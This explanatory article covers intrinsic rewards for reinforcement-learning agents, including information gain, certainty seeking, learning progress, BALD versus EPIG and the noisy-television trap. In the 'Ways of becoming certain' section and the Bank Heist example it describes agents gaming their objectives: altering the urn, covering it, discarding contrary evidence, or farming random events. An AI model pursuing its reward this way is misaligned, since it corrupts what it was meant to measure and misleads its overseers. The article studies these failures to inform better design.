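# Learning agents rewarded for gaining information or certainty, and the side effects on their behaviour

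## What it means to reward an agent for reducing uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting. The agent picks an action, its environment returns an observation and usually a number called the reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for picking the next action given everything that has happened so far, and a good policy collects as much reward as possible over time. In most applications the reward comes from success at a task, such as scoring points in a game. Some designers add an intrinsic reward, or use it alone, which the agent's own software computes from changes in its predictions or probabilities. One common form rewards the agent for becoming less uncertain.

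Designers usually reward agents for reducing uncertainty because, when task rewards are rare, an agent that seeks only those rewards may never find one. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) describe rewarding an agent for gaining knowledge as a principled and general way to make it explore. But uncertainty can also fall without the agent finding anything out. An information-seeking objective rewards the agent for observations that change its beliefs, while a certainty-seeking objective rewards it for having concentrated beliefs or predictable observations, however it comes by them.

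### Beliefs measured in bits

Suppose an agent faces an urn of ten balls. It is either urn A, with nine red balls and one black, or urn B, with one red and nine black. The agent can draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Its "beliefs" are the probabilities that its program stores. Before the draw, it gives urn A a probability of 90%, which is its prior. After the draw, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each urn's probability by the chance of drawing a ball of that colour from that urn, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The new probabilities are called the posterior. A red ball raises the probability of urn A to 98.8%, and a black ball lowers it to 50%.

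Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, a two-headed coin has none, and the agent's 90/10 split between the urns has 0.47 bits. Drawing a red ball would lower that to 0.10 bits, while drawing a black ball would raise it to one bit, because the agent would then consider the two urns equally likely.

Information gain measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. It is the divergence of the posterior from the prior (the average, under the posterior, of the logarithm of new probability over old). The red ball gives 0.10 bits and the black ball 0.74, so the black ball is much more informative, even though it leaves the agent less certain than before. An objective based on information gain therefore rewards the agent well for drawing the black ball, while one based on falls in entropy penalizes it by 0.53 bits. Aslanides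 and colleagues define their information-gain reward as the fall in entropy, which makes no difference on average because both quantities have an expected value of 0.21 bits before the draw.

Even an agent that knows it has urn A cannot be certain which ball comes next. Each draw still has 0.47 bits of entropy (the same as the prior, by coincidence). This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness and data cannot remove it. The agent's uncertainty about which urn it has is epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge that more draws can supply. Before the first draw, the agent's total uncertainty about the next ball is 0.68 bits, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.21 is epistemic.

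### What a consistent agent can expect of its own beliefs

Red comes up 82% of the time and black 18%. Weighted by those chances, the average posterior confidence in urn A is 0.82 × 98.8% + 0.18 × 50%, or 90%, the same as before the draw. A consistent reasoner can't expect any plan for gathering evidence to raise their confidence in a fixed proposition, because a likely small rise has to be balanced by an unlikely large fall. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave this rule its popular name.

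Uncertainty, by contrast, can be expected to fall. In the urn case it drops from 0.47 bits to an average of 0.26. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives an example with a continuous unknown, the success rate of a repeated trial. The analyst's prior centres on one half, and the analyst considers two more trials, which will yield no, one or two successes with probabilities 3/10, 4/10 and 3/10. The estimated rate would then move to 1/3, stay at 1/2 or move to 2/3. These estimates still average to 1/2, but the variance of the analyst's belief shrinks by a third on average. A consistent agent can therefore plan to become more certain about the urn, but not to become more certain that the urn is A. An agent that can reliably make itself more certain of A is either updating incorrectly or changing the fact itself.

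Someone checking an agent from outside who already knows the answer can predict which way the agent's beliefs will drift. In an example from *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and its expected posterior is 60% if it is true and 40% if it is false. This drift towards the truth is normal in learning. The rule that the expected posterior equals the prior applies to expectations that the agent computes from its own prior.

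Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the principle into a test. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, they measure uncertainty as p(1−p) and movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. For a consistent Bayesian, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, someone waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin shows heads, she moves to 50% and then to 0 or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. If it shows tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which matches the fall in her uncertainty from 3/16 to zero.

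Real forecasts do not always pass this test. Augenblick and Rabin found that more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events moved their beliefs 20% more than the resulting certainty justified. An algorithm that estimates the home team's chances during baseball games erred slightly in the other direction, gaining more certainty than the movement in its estimates could account for. This second error is the one to watch for in an agent rewarded for certainty.

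### Information as a means, and as an end

Suppose the agent now earns one point for naming the urn correctly. Guessing A immediately earns 0.9 points on average. Drawing one ball first does not raise this average, because A is still the best guess after a red ball, and A and B are equally good guesses after a black one. Drawing two balls raises the average to 0.972, because two black balls make the odds nine to one in favour of B. The value of information is the expected improvement in the agent's decisions, measured in units of the task's reward. It is 0.072 points for two draws and zero for one, even though the single draw has an information gain of 0.21 bits.

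An agent rewarded only for the task seeks information only to do the task better. It will give up as much as 0.072 points for two draws, and it stops drawing once further answers cannot improve its guess. An agent rewarded for each bit of information draws whether or not the answer is useful for the task, and continues as long as there is something left to learn.

Aslanides and colleagues tested both kinds of agent in small simulated mazes with hidden tiles that dispense reward. Their information-seeking agent found a dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. The reward-maximising agent's behaviour depended on its model of the world. When the model allowed for only one dispenser of known value, the agent stayed at the first one it found. With a more open-ended model it explored more, since a better dispenser might lie elsewhere, but in one illustrated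 maze it settled for a poor dispenser and never found the good one. An agent that seeks information only as a means to reward can therefore stop exploring too soon, which is the problem that intrinsic rewards were supposed to fix. These were toy worlds with crude short-range planning, but the contrast follows from the agents' objectives.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two motives apart in a less transparent system. Experimenters offer the agent several actions of similar value for the task. An agent with an intrinsic drive should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when they switch off the intrinsic signal.

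A third case is an agent that values certainty as an end. If the agent updates correctly on a fact that doesn't change, it gets the same 0.21 bits for the first draw as an agent that values information as an end. The two objectives diverge once the agent's actions can affect the fact itself, the flow of observations or the updating.

### A short history

In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber built an agent that earned reward whenever its predictions were wrong, expecting it to seek out what it did not yet understand. Schmidhuber (1991) explained in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that such an agent fixes on whatever is inherently unpredictable, where its errors never shrink. The new design instead rewarded changes in the reliability of the predictions, and in a partly random world of 100 states its prediction error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. Storck, Hochreiter and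 Schmidhuber (1995) recast the reward as information gain in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*. To capture nearly all the information in a larger test world, their agent needed 26 million steps, compared with 1.6 billion for random exploration. They also warned that one can always design an environment in which curiosity may "kill the cat", or at least hurt performance at the task. From 2011 Laurent Orseau developed the theory of knowledge-seeking agents, idealised Bayesian reasoners that use no external reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe these agents as maximising either entropy gain or expected information gain, and report that in the long run they learn their environment perfectly. In work on assistance games, from 2016, the agent is instead uncertain about what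 reward it should be maximising, and has to learn that from a person.

### What the agent is uncertain about

That last step matters because the meaning of a phrase like "gaining certainty about its programming" depends on where a designer has put the uncertainty.

Schmidhuber's curious agent is uncertain about the world, specifically which observations follow which actions, but not about its goal, which is written into its code. It can become certain about its programming only in the sense that the parameters of its world model settle, and it learns nothing about its goal in the process.

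An agent in an assistance game is programmed to satisfy a person's preferences, but its code doesn't specify what they are. The agent infers them from what the person says and does, so gaining certainty about its programming means narrowing its probability distribution over those preferences. The preferences are facts about the person rather than the machine, so she can contradict a wrong estimate as long as the agent treats her objections as evidence.

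An agent can also be uncertain about its own parameters, including those of its reward model, the learned estimate of what it is supposed to achieve. A designer might train several copies of the reward model and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Certainty then means that the copies agree, but they can agree and still be wrong, because copies trained on the same skewed judgments tend to repeat the same mistake. A reward model describes people's wishes but is part of the agent, so training can reduce its uncertainty without teaching the agent anything more about those people.

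With language models, the uncertainty may be narrower still, covering only the model's probabilities for its own next word. Some training methods compute a "curiosity" bonus from how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer. Amayuelas and colleagues object to the name because a system can be uncertain about its outputs in ways unrelated to what it knows about the world. The same objection applies to rewards for concentrating those probabilities on fewer words, since a model can become more certain of its next word without knowing more about the world. Amayuelas and colleagues do concede that a deployed model's predictions can improve as observations build up in its context, even though its parameters stay fixed.

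### Ways of becoming certain

In the urn example, if the designer rewards the agent for certainty about the urn's contents, the agent can earn that reward by drawing more balls. After enough draws, it will be close to certain of the right answer.

If the agent can also handle the balls, it can become certain more quickly by tipping them out and putting in ten red ones. It then knows exactly what the urn contains, but it has changed the thing it was supposed to measure. An agent that is uncertain about a person's wishes can do something similar if its actions can alter those wishes or the goal its learning process ends up with.

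An agent rewarded for predictable observations can earn that reward by putting a lid on the urn. It then sees the same lid at every step and predicts it perfectly, but learns nothing about what is inside.

The agent can also avoid contrary evidence. This gains nothing for a consistent Bayesian, because declining to draw leaves the probability of urn A at 90%, and stopping after a lucky run of red does not raise that probability on average. But an agent that fails to account for how it selected its evidence can become much more certain this way. If it puts every black ball back without recording it, three recorded reds raise the odds on urn A from nine to one to 6,561 to one, whichever urn it is drawing from. Faulty interpretation has the same effect. Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote in 1631 that their trials treated both fear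 and lack of fear as proof of guilt.

Augenblick and Rabin show that strong confirmation bias produces the same pattern of too little movement and too much confidence. A reviewer cannot detect it from a single run, because an honest agent may also reach certainty in small steps. The test needs a collection of runs, and their rule of thumb is to apply it only where the total movement across the collection is at least 3, about sixteen times the average for the two-coin question.

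## Choosing which quantity to reward

Suppose an agent can look at one of four things at each step. A screen shows a new toss of a fair coin every time. A lever always lights up the same colour, either red or green, and the agent considers the two equally likely. A bent coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, and the agent considers these two rates equally likely. A lamp is always on. The agent knows all this in advance, including that the screen's coin is fair.

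At first, the screen, the lever and the bent coin are equally hard to predict, with one bit of entropy each, while the lamp has none. The agent can learn nothing from the screen, but one pull of the lever reveals its fixed colour, a gain of one bit, and one toss of the bent coin gives 0.19 bits of information about its bias. The table below gives the average reward, in bits, for the first and second try of each option. The picks are those of an agent that looks one step ahead.

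| Option | Prediction error or entropy-seeking | Learning progress | Information gain | Surprise minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1, then 1 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | −1, then −1 |
| Lever | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 1, then 0 | −1, then 0 |
| Bent coin | 1, then 0.95 | 0.32, then 0.26 | 0.19, then 0.14 | −1, then −0.95 |
| Lamp | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| **First pick** | Any but the lamp | Lever | Lever | Lamp |
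| **Pick after one try of each** | Screen | Bent coin | Bent coin | Lamp or lever |

### Rewarding surprise

Prediction error is the cheapest of these quantities to compute. The agent's model assigns a probability to each possible observation, the agent acts, and the software pays out according to how improbable the actual observation was:

reward = −log₂ p(observation)

The model then updates and the cycle repeats. Some designs use the squared distance between the predicted and actual observation instead. In the logarithmic form, the reward the agent expects equals the entropy of its prediction, so it seeks out whatever it cannot predict, regardless of why. The agent starts out indifferent between the screen, the lever and the bent coin. After trying each of them, it can predict the lever fully and the bent coin slightly, so it watches the screen from then on.

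Orseau's early knowledge-seeking agents put the same idea into a fully Bayesian form. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes them alongside later alternatives. The agent has a set of hypotheses about its environment and currently assigns each hypothesis ν a probability w(ν) of being true. Each hypothesis gives an observation e a probability ν(e), and the agent's overall prediction ξ(e) is the average of these probabilities, weighted by w(ν). The Shannon agent receives a reward of −log ξ(e), and the Square agent receives −ξ(e). Square's reward lies between −1 and 0, but Shannon's has no upper limit, so a sufficiently improbable observation can outweigh anything else. Aslanides and colleagues note that this also makes planning awkward, because their planner needs an upper limit on reward and the designer has to choose one arbitrarily.

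Both agents learn well in an environment without randomness, because only what they haven't yet learned can surprise them. If the environment includes randomness, they can get stuck watching it because it remains surprising.

Surprise minimisation reverses the sign of the surprise reward, giving the agent log₂ p(observation). The agent goes straight to the lamp and stays there, because it would lose one bit of reward by pulling the lever, and afterwards the lever would be no better than the lamp. This is the only objective in the table that penalises observations that might teach the agent something. The others reward such observations, though some also reward noise.

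### Rewarding learning

Learning progress corrects the fixation on noise by paying for improvement in the model's predictions. After the agent sees an observation, the software updates the model, asks the new version to predict the same observation again, and pays the difference:

reward = log₂ p_new(observation) − log₂ p_old(observation)

The agent earns nothing from the screen, because it knows the coin is fair and seeing one toss does not change its forecast. Its forecast of the lever's colour goes from a probability of one half to certainty, which is worth one bit. If the bent coin lands heads, the agent's forecast of heads rises from 50% to 62.5%, which is worth 0.32 bits. That is more than the 0.19 bits it has learned about the bias, because the model is tested on the same toss it has just trained on. The excess does not change the ranking here, but it means that this form of learning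 progress does not exactly measure what the agent has learned.

Bayesian information gain measures that directly. Orseau's third knowledge-seeking agent, the Kullback-Leibler or KL agent, receives the fall in the entropy of w when it takes an observation into account. (Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, is the divergence that measured information gain for the urn.) Aslanides derives a useful identity for the gain that the agent can expect before it acts:

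expected gain = Σ w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ)

When the agent observes e, Bayes' rule multiplies its belief in each hypothesis ν by ν(e)/ξ(e), the probability of e under ν divided by its probability under the mixture ξ. The logarithm of that ratio, averaged over observations distributed according to ν, is the divergence of ν from the mixture. The expected information gain is the average of these divergences across hypotheses, weighted by the agent's current posterior. An option is therefore worth trying to the extent that the predictions of the hypotheses the agent still considers plausible differ from their weighted average.

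For the screen there is only one hypothesis, which is also the mixture, so the divergence is zero. For the lever, each hypothesis assigns a probability of 100% to its own colour and the mixture assigns it 50%, so the divergence is one bit. For the bent coin, each hypothesis assigns 75% to one side and the mixture assigns it 50%, so the divergence is 0.19 bits. The KL agent pulls the lever once and then keeps tossing the bent coin, with smaller and smaller returns. It can expect at most one bit in total from the coin, because it started with only one bit of uncertainty about the bias.

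These figures depend on what the designer has told the agent. If the agent did not know that the screen's coin was fair and considered every bias equally likely, the first toss on the screen would give it 0.28 bits, more than it would get from the bent coin. The screen would keep rewarding the agent until it had learned the coin's odds.

Aslanides found the same dependence in a simulated maze, running each agent 50 times for 200 steps. When the agent knew the layout and was unsure only where a reward dispenser stood, the KL agent visited 77% of the maze on average, against 66% for both Shannon and Square. When the agent was separately unsure about every tile, the figures were 99% for KL, 73% for Shannon and 87% for Square. In the first case, the KL agent had nothing left to learn once it had found the dispenser, so it wandered at random. The choice of hypotheses affected its exploration about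 as much as the choice of reward did. The KL agent also needed the most computation, since its planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses.

### Information gain in a neural network

A neural network that predicts a robot's movements has many numerical weights and no list of hypotheses. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, extended information gain to this case by treating every weight as uncertain and storing a mean and a variance for it. The agent's reward becomes:

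total reward = task reward + η × KL(weights after ‖ weights before)

At each step, VIME estimates how far the latest observation would shift the stored means and variances, and η scales the agent's reward for that shift. VIME also adds the observation to a pool of recent experience and periodically trains the network on random samples from it. If the weights represented exactly the unknowns in the four-option example and VIME could update them exactly, its rewards would match the information-gain column.

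In practice, the software divides each shift by the median shift over recent runs before calculating the bonus. This keeps the bonus on a steady scale, but it also means that a typical shift still produces a bonus of about η when little remains to learn, whereas an exact information gain would fade.

The other departure is that VIME treats the weights' uncertainties as independent of each other. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) used a better approximation with the same policy-learning algorithm and found considerably more efficient exploration on all three test tasks. So the reward depends on the quality of the approximation as well as on what there is to learn.

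Even the rough version worked well in the original tests. Houthooft and colleagues used three simulated control tasks that gave no reward until the agent reached a goal, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal, and agents given a bonus for prediction error also did poorly. Agents using VIME reached it in most cases. Setting η too high made the agent put exploration ahead of the task, and setting it too low had no effect, but a wide range in between worked.

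They also connect VIME to learning progress. If progress is measured by how much more compactly the model can describe the agent's whole history, then under exact updating it equals the same divergence with its two arguments swapped. They noticed no significant difference between the two versions in their experiments, and attributed this to the small size of each update. For large updates, the difference can be drastic. For example, after one pull of the lever, the swapped divergence is infinite because the agent had given a 50% probability to a colour it now knows to be impossible.

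An agent can also use information gain without mixing it into the task's reward. BayesExp, an algorithm by Tor Lattimore that Aslanides describes, pursues the task but calculates at each step how much information a purely exploring agent could expect to gain. If that amount exceeds a threshold, the agent explores for a while. The threshold shrinks over time, so smaller expected gains become enough to trigger exploration.

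### When parameters are the wrong target

An agent rewarded for learning about its own parameters may seek out facts that pin them down and never affect a prediction anyone needs. Researchers have studied this mostly in active learning, where a model chooses which examples to have labelled. The standard criterion there is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. For a candidate input x with unknown label y, and parameters θ:

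BALD(x) = H[y | x] − average over θ of H[y | x, θ]

H stands for entropy. The formula takes the total uncertainty about the label and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known. For the urn, the same subtraction left the epistemic part of the uncertainty. BALD is therefore the same quantity as information gain about the parameters. In practice, software draws several parameter settings, for instance from an ensemble of models, and picks the input for which each setting gives a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

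*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that data can provide a lot of information about a model's parameters while barely improving its useful predictions. In its example, a model must predict an unknown smooth curve between 0 and 1. Readings of the curve are noisy, and the curve's value at one point gives almost no information about its value far away. Suppose the model receives a hundred readings, taken at 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000. With the paper's settings, each reading gives half a bit of information about the curve, 50 bits in all, but almost none about the stretch between 0 and 1. As the number and spacing of the readings grow together, BALD's score goes to infinity while the gain in useful predictions goes to zero.

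A large neural network can have the same problem because it has many redundant parameters. BALD also doesn't account for which inputs the model will be used on. In a big, messy pool of examples, the parameter settings often disagree most on the strangest ones.

Their alternative, expected predictive information gain or EPIG, asks how much a label would help with predictions elsewhere. It needs a sample of target inputs, written x*, that represent what the model will face:

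EPIG(x) = average over x* and y of (H[y* | x*] − H[y* | x*, x, y])

EPIG is the expected fall in uncertainty about the label y* of a randomly drawn target input. Suppose the agent in the four-option example only has to predict tosses of the bent coin. An agent rewarded with BALD still chooses the lever, which scores one bit against the coin's 0.19. Under EPIG the lever scores zero, and the agent chooses the bent coin, where one toss lowers the entropy of the next by 0.05 bits.

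*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the criterion to David MacKay, who proposed it in 1992 as "mean marginal information gain". The paper also examines a compromise that takes BALD and subtracts the information that would still be missing after labelling a whole test set.

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared BALD, EPIG and random choice on classification problems. In a two-dimensional problem with a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels, BALD selected points at the edges of the space and did far worse than random choice. Enlarging the pool made BALD's results even worse. On three standard datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech), EPIG matched or beat BALD.

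They also ran three tests on images of handwritten digits, and EPIG did best in all three. Its lead was largest when the task was only to tell 1s from 7s and the pool contained every digit. It kept most of its advantage when the software had no sample of target inputs and drew them from the pool instead. EPIG's own proposers ran these tests, which cover only classification, with a model that selects examples but does not act in a world. But the weakness they found in BALD follows from its formula and applies to any agent rewarded for information about its parameters.

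EPIG takes more computation in classification because it has to compare every candidate with many target inputs. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG also fails to account for how new data would help to learn the model's hyperparameters, the settings that govern how the model generalises. In the curve example, those would include how quickly the curve can bend.

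### Whether the best-paid behaviour is the most informative

An objective could fail even when the agent optimises it perfectly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) define good exploration without reference to any reward and check which rewards lead to it. Under their definition, policy A explores at least as well as policy B if some randomised procedure can turn A's history into one that B might have produced. The procedure cannot depend on which world is real and must work in every possible world to any required accuracy, but A may take as much extra time as it needs.

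The main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent chooses permanently between two modes. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes blank. If it plays, the display responds to its button presses with random digits and colours, by a rule the agent already knows. It can hear the alarm in either mode. Inspecting is strictly better exploration, because an agent that inspected could simulate the display's output with a few coin tosses, while an agent that played can't simulate the answer to whether the alarm will ever ring, since any finite silence fits both a late alarm and no alarm. The display corresponds to the screen in the earlier example, and inspecting corresponds to pulling a lever that the agent can pull only once, at the beginning.

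The Shannon and Square rewards lead a perfect optimiser to skip the inspection, however much it discounts later rewards. Empowerment, a reward for having influence over future observations, has the same effect, and a bonus for rarely seen observations does too once the agent is scored over 64 steps or more. Information gain favours inspection over any finite horizon and under any discounting. But if the agent adds up its gains over unlimited time without discounting, every policy earns exactly two bits, so information gain no longer favours inspection. This is because an agent that skipped the inspection would still grow more confident during a long silence that no alarm was coming, and its average uncertainty would also approach zero.

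A second example is a reward for how far the agent's beliefs move. The agent can either see four unknown fair bits all at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is four bits for the full answer and three for the partial one, so it correctly favours the full answer. A reward equal to the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for the full answer and 3 for the partial one, because each newly seen bit moves the probabilities again. Squaring the changes removes this incentive on average, by the same equality that Augenblick and Rabin's test relies on.

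Viteri and colleagues also prove that rewarding information gain works under certain conditions. The sets of possible worlds, actions and observations must be finite, and the agent must initially give every world a nonzero probability. The undiscounted total reward must equal the expected rise in a continuous, strictly convex score of the posterior, which is a score that rises on average with every informative observation. Information gain and squared movement both meet this requirement. Under these conditions, any strict improvement in exploration increases the agent's total reward. If any policies can reproduce what every other policy would have seen, exactly those policies get the highest total reward.

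A designer can check these conditions for a maze with a known set of layouts, but can hardly do so for an open-ended environment. Sometimes no policy can explore fully, for example when reading one unknown bit makes it impossible to read another. The choice of reward can then only determine which compromise the agent makes.

The paper proposes a score that rewards every strict improvement for any set of possible worlds, finite or infinite, and needs no prior. It still requires finitely many actions and observations, and no algorithm can compute it in general. A simplified version gave lower error than the squared-movement reward in 18 of 22 small sets of worlds, tied in two and did worse in two. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins, and the paper does not claim that the score is better in general. The proofs concern perfect optimisers, so they do not show how often a trained agent would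 find the bad optimum.

### Estimating information gain from predictions alone

Calculating exact information gain requires access to a model's beliefs about the world. A large sequence model, such as a language model, outputs only predictions, though these adapt to the examples in its input. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) ask in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* whether those predictions are enough to reward an agent for learning.

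The new reward compares two forecasts of everything the agent sees after a given observation, one made with that observation in the model's input and one with it masked out. If the model learned something lasting from the observation, its later forecasts should be better with the observation than without it.

In general environments, provably no reward built from finitely many predictions of what the agent will observe can match information gain, on average, in every case. One reason is that an observation can improve the next prediction without teaching the agent anything about how the world works. An agent that knows a building perfectly can still predict its next view better after seeing which room it is in, and a prediction-based reward would reward that improvement as if it were learning.

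The situation is better when each trial is independent of the last, as in a series of separate experiments. The new reward then underestimates information gain, while learning progress overestimates it. For the bent coin, the true gain from the first toss is 0.19 bits, but learning progress gives 0.32. The new reward gives 0.05 if only one more toss follows, and approaches 0.19 as the number of later tosses grows.

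Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents on three tasks of this independent kind: sampling an unknown function whose readings were noisier in some places than others, breaking codes in the game Mastermind, and working out the rules of a symbolic world called Alchemy. In the function task, the new reward and learning progress both did as well as training directly on the validation score, though neither was consistently better than the other across the three tasks. Prediction error did worse in the function task than choosing points at random. In Mastermind and Alchemy it was competitive until the experimenters randomly corrupted some of the feedback, and then it did worse than random play.

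All three tasks come from the class where the theory predicts success, so the experiments do not test the harder case in which actions have lasting effects. The sequence models were trained on randomly chosen actions, and according to the paper, their predictions may be worse on the unusual data that a curious agent collects. An agent whose reward is calculated from such a model could then be rewarded because of the model's errors.

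### The objectives compared

| Objective | What it pays for | What it ignores | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error; Shannon and Square agents | Observations that the model thought unlikely | Whether the error can ever shrink | Reward stays high in one place while predictions there stop improving |
| Learning progress | Better prediction of what the agent has just seen | Whether the improvement carries over to new observations | Reward keeps coming while error on fresh data stays flat |
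| Information gain (KL agent) | Changes in belief about a listed set of hypotheses | Usefulness for the task, and anything missing from the list | The agent keeps investigating after its task performance has levelled off |
| VIME | Shifts in the approximate distribution over a network's weights | Errors in the approximation | The bonus holds steady after the network has stopped improving |
| BALD | Information about the model's parameters | Which inputs the model will face | Queries cluster on oddities, and accuracy falls below that of random choice |
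| EPIG | Expected improvement on a sample of target inputs | Inputs outside the sample, and the model's hyperparameters | Good results on the targets and poor ones just outside them |
| Absolute belief movement | The total distance that beliefs travel | Where the beliefs end up | Many small updates and an unanswered question at the end |
| Surprise minimisation | Observations that the model can already predict | Whether the agent has learned anything | The range of things the agent observes narrows |

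## Separating what can be learned from noise

In the four-option example, a reward for prediction error sent the agent to the screen and kept it there. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves. The agent in the four-option example started with the information that the screen was random, but a neural network starts without it, so its designer needs a way to tell which of the network's errors will shrink with practice.

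### How randomness holds an agent

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a television with 200 pixels, each randomly black (0) or white (1). A model's best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel. Each prediction is then off by 0.5, so the distance between the predicted and actual picture is always √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07.

Suppose a poster with 200 pixels that never change hangs next to the television. An untrained model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07 on the poster too, so looking at either object gives the same reward at first. Each look at the poster trains the model, so the error and the reward there fall towards zero, while the reward for watching the television stays at 7.07. The learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward, so the agent spends more of its time watching the television. It then collects less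 data about everything else, and its model of the rest of the world stops improving. An unseen poster in another room would also give a reward of 7.07, but only until the model had learned it, and the agent would have to walk there.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, describe the difficulty by splitting the expected squared error into three parts:

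expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

A model's prediction error comes from noise, bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the world. Bias is what a given kind of model gets wrong on average, whichever data it sees. Variance comes from the limited data the model has seen, and more data reduces it. A curious agent should therefore look for high variance, but it can observe only the total error.

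Bias can trap an agent just as noise does. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the world can all cause the same problem. For example, a display might show digits generated by a fixed rule that the agent's network is too small to learn, or a switch in a room the agent can't see into might control a lamp. Neither is random, but the agent's prediction error stays high, and so does its reward. With a larger network in the first case or a second camera in the second, the agent could learn to predict what it sees, and the reward would fade.

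### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in the video games they used for most of their experiments, so they built a test for it. They put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, starting in the room furthest from the goal, and gave it one point for reaching the goal. With no other reward, the agent never found the goal. When they added a reward for prediction error, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

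The curious agent had two versions, both of which predicted features of the next image instead of raw pixels. The first took its features from a fixed random network. The second took them from a network trained to work out which action the agent had taken between two views, which should filter out things the agent does not affect.

They then added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Both versions learned much more slowly, though some runs consistently reached the goal after longer training. The action-based features did not protect against this noise because the agent itself was changing the picture.

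Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found a trap of this kind in an ordinary game. In *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and re-enters. A curious agent learned to leave and re-enter repeatedly while dropping dynamite, because its model could not predict the banks' locations or the explosions. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

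### Subtracting the noise

The remedy that Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose is to estimate the aleatoric uncertainty and subtract it. Their network gives two outputs for each pixel, a predicted value and a predicted variance. In its basic form, training minimises:

loss = squared error / (2 × variance) + ½ log(variance)

Predicting a higher variance reduces the first term of the loss, which contains the error, but increases the second. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error. The agent's reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. With a multiple of one, a television pixel with a squared error of 0.25 and a predicted variance of 0.25 gives the agent no reward.

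Their first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by an identical image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A plain squared-error reward stayed higher for the random pairs, but the corrected reward became equal for both. In grid mazes with four or six rooms, they gave the agent an action that only filled about half of its next view with random values. An ordinary curious agent then visited far fewer states, while the corrected agent was almost unaffected. In *Super Mario* and *Space Invaders*, they added an action that replaced the game's picture with unrelated photographs, and the corrected agent outperformed all the other agents. Without the photographs, two agents that do not predict raw pixels did better than the corrected agent.

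The variance estimate is the weak point. The network can lower its loss by raising the variance wherever its error is currently high, even where more training would reduce that error. Subtracting the variance can then cancel the reward for things the agent could still learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation of learnable error from noise is not guaranteed. They also note that the estimates may become less reliable on unfamiliar data, which a curious agent seeks out.

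### Rewarding improvement

Rewarding learning progress should avoid the trap, because predictions of static do not improve. But the simple version tests the model on the observation it has just trained on, which is why it gave too much reward for the bent coin. With a neural network, it can also reward static, because one training step moves the prediction closer to a frame the agent will never see again.

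Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a version called learning progress monitoring, or LPM. The software updates its world model at intervals, and a second network learns to predict how large an error the previous version of that model would make in a given situation. When a new observation arrives, the reward is:

reward = predicted log error of the old model − actual log error of the current model

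The current model has not yet trained on the new observation, so memorisation can't lower its error on it. For random static, the old and current models' errors are equal on average, so the average reward is zero.

On the handwritten digits, LPM's reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 steps. Aleatoric subtraction took about 400 steps and gave more reward for the random pairs in the meantime. Hou and colleagues also tested pure exploration in a 3D maze with 2,176 positions. LPM reached the most positions when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when a random photograph appeared if the agent stood idle (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier views reached the most, with 1,276.

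Another test used an underpowered car with an extra control that froze it and returned random readings. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds some of the agents covered.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
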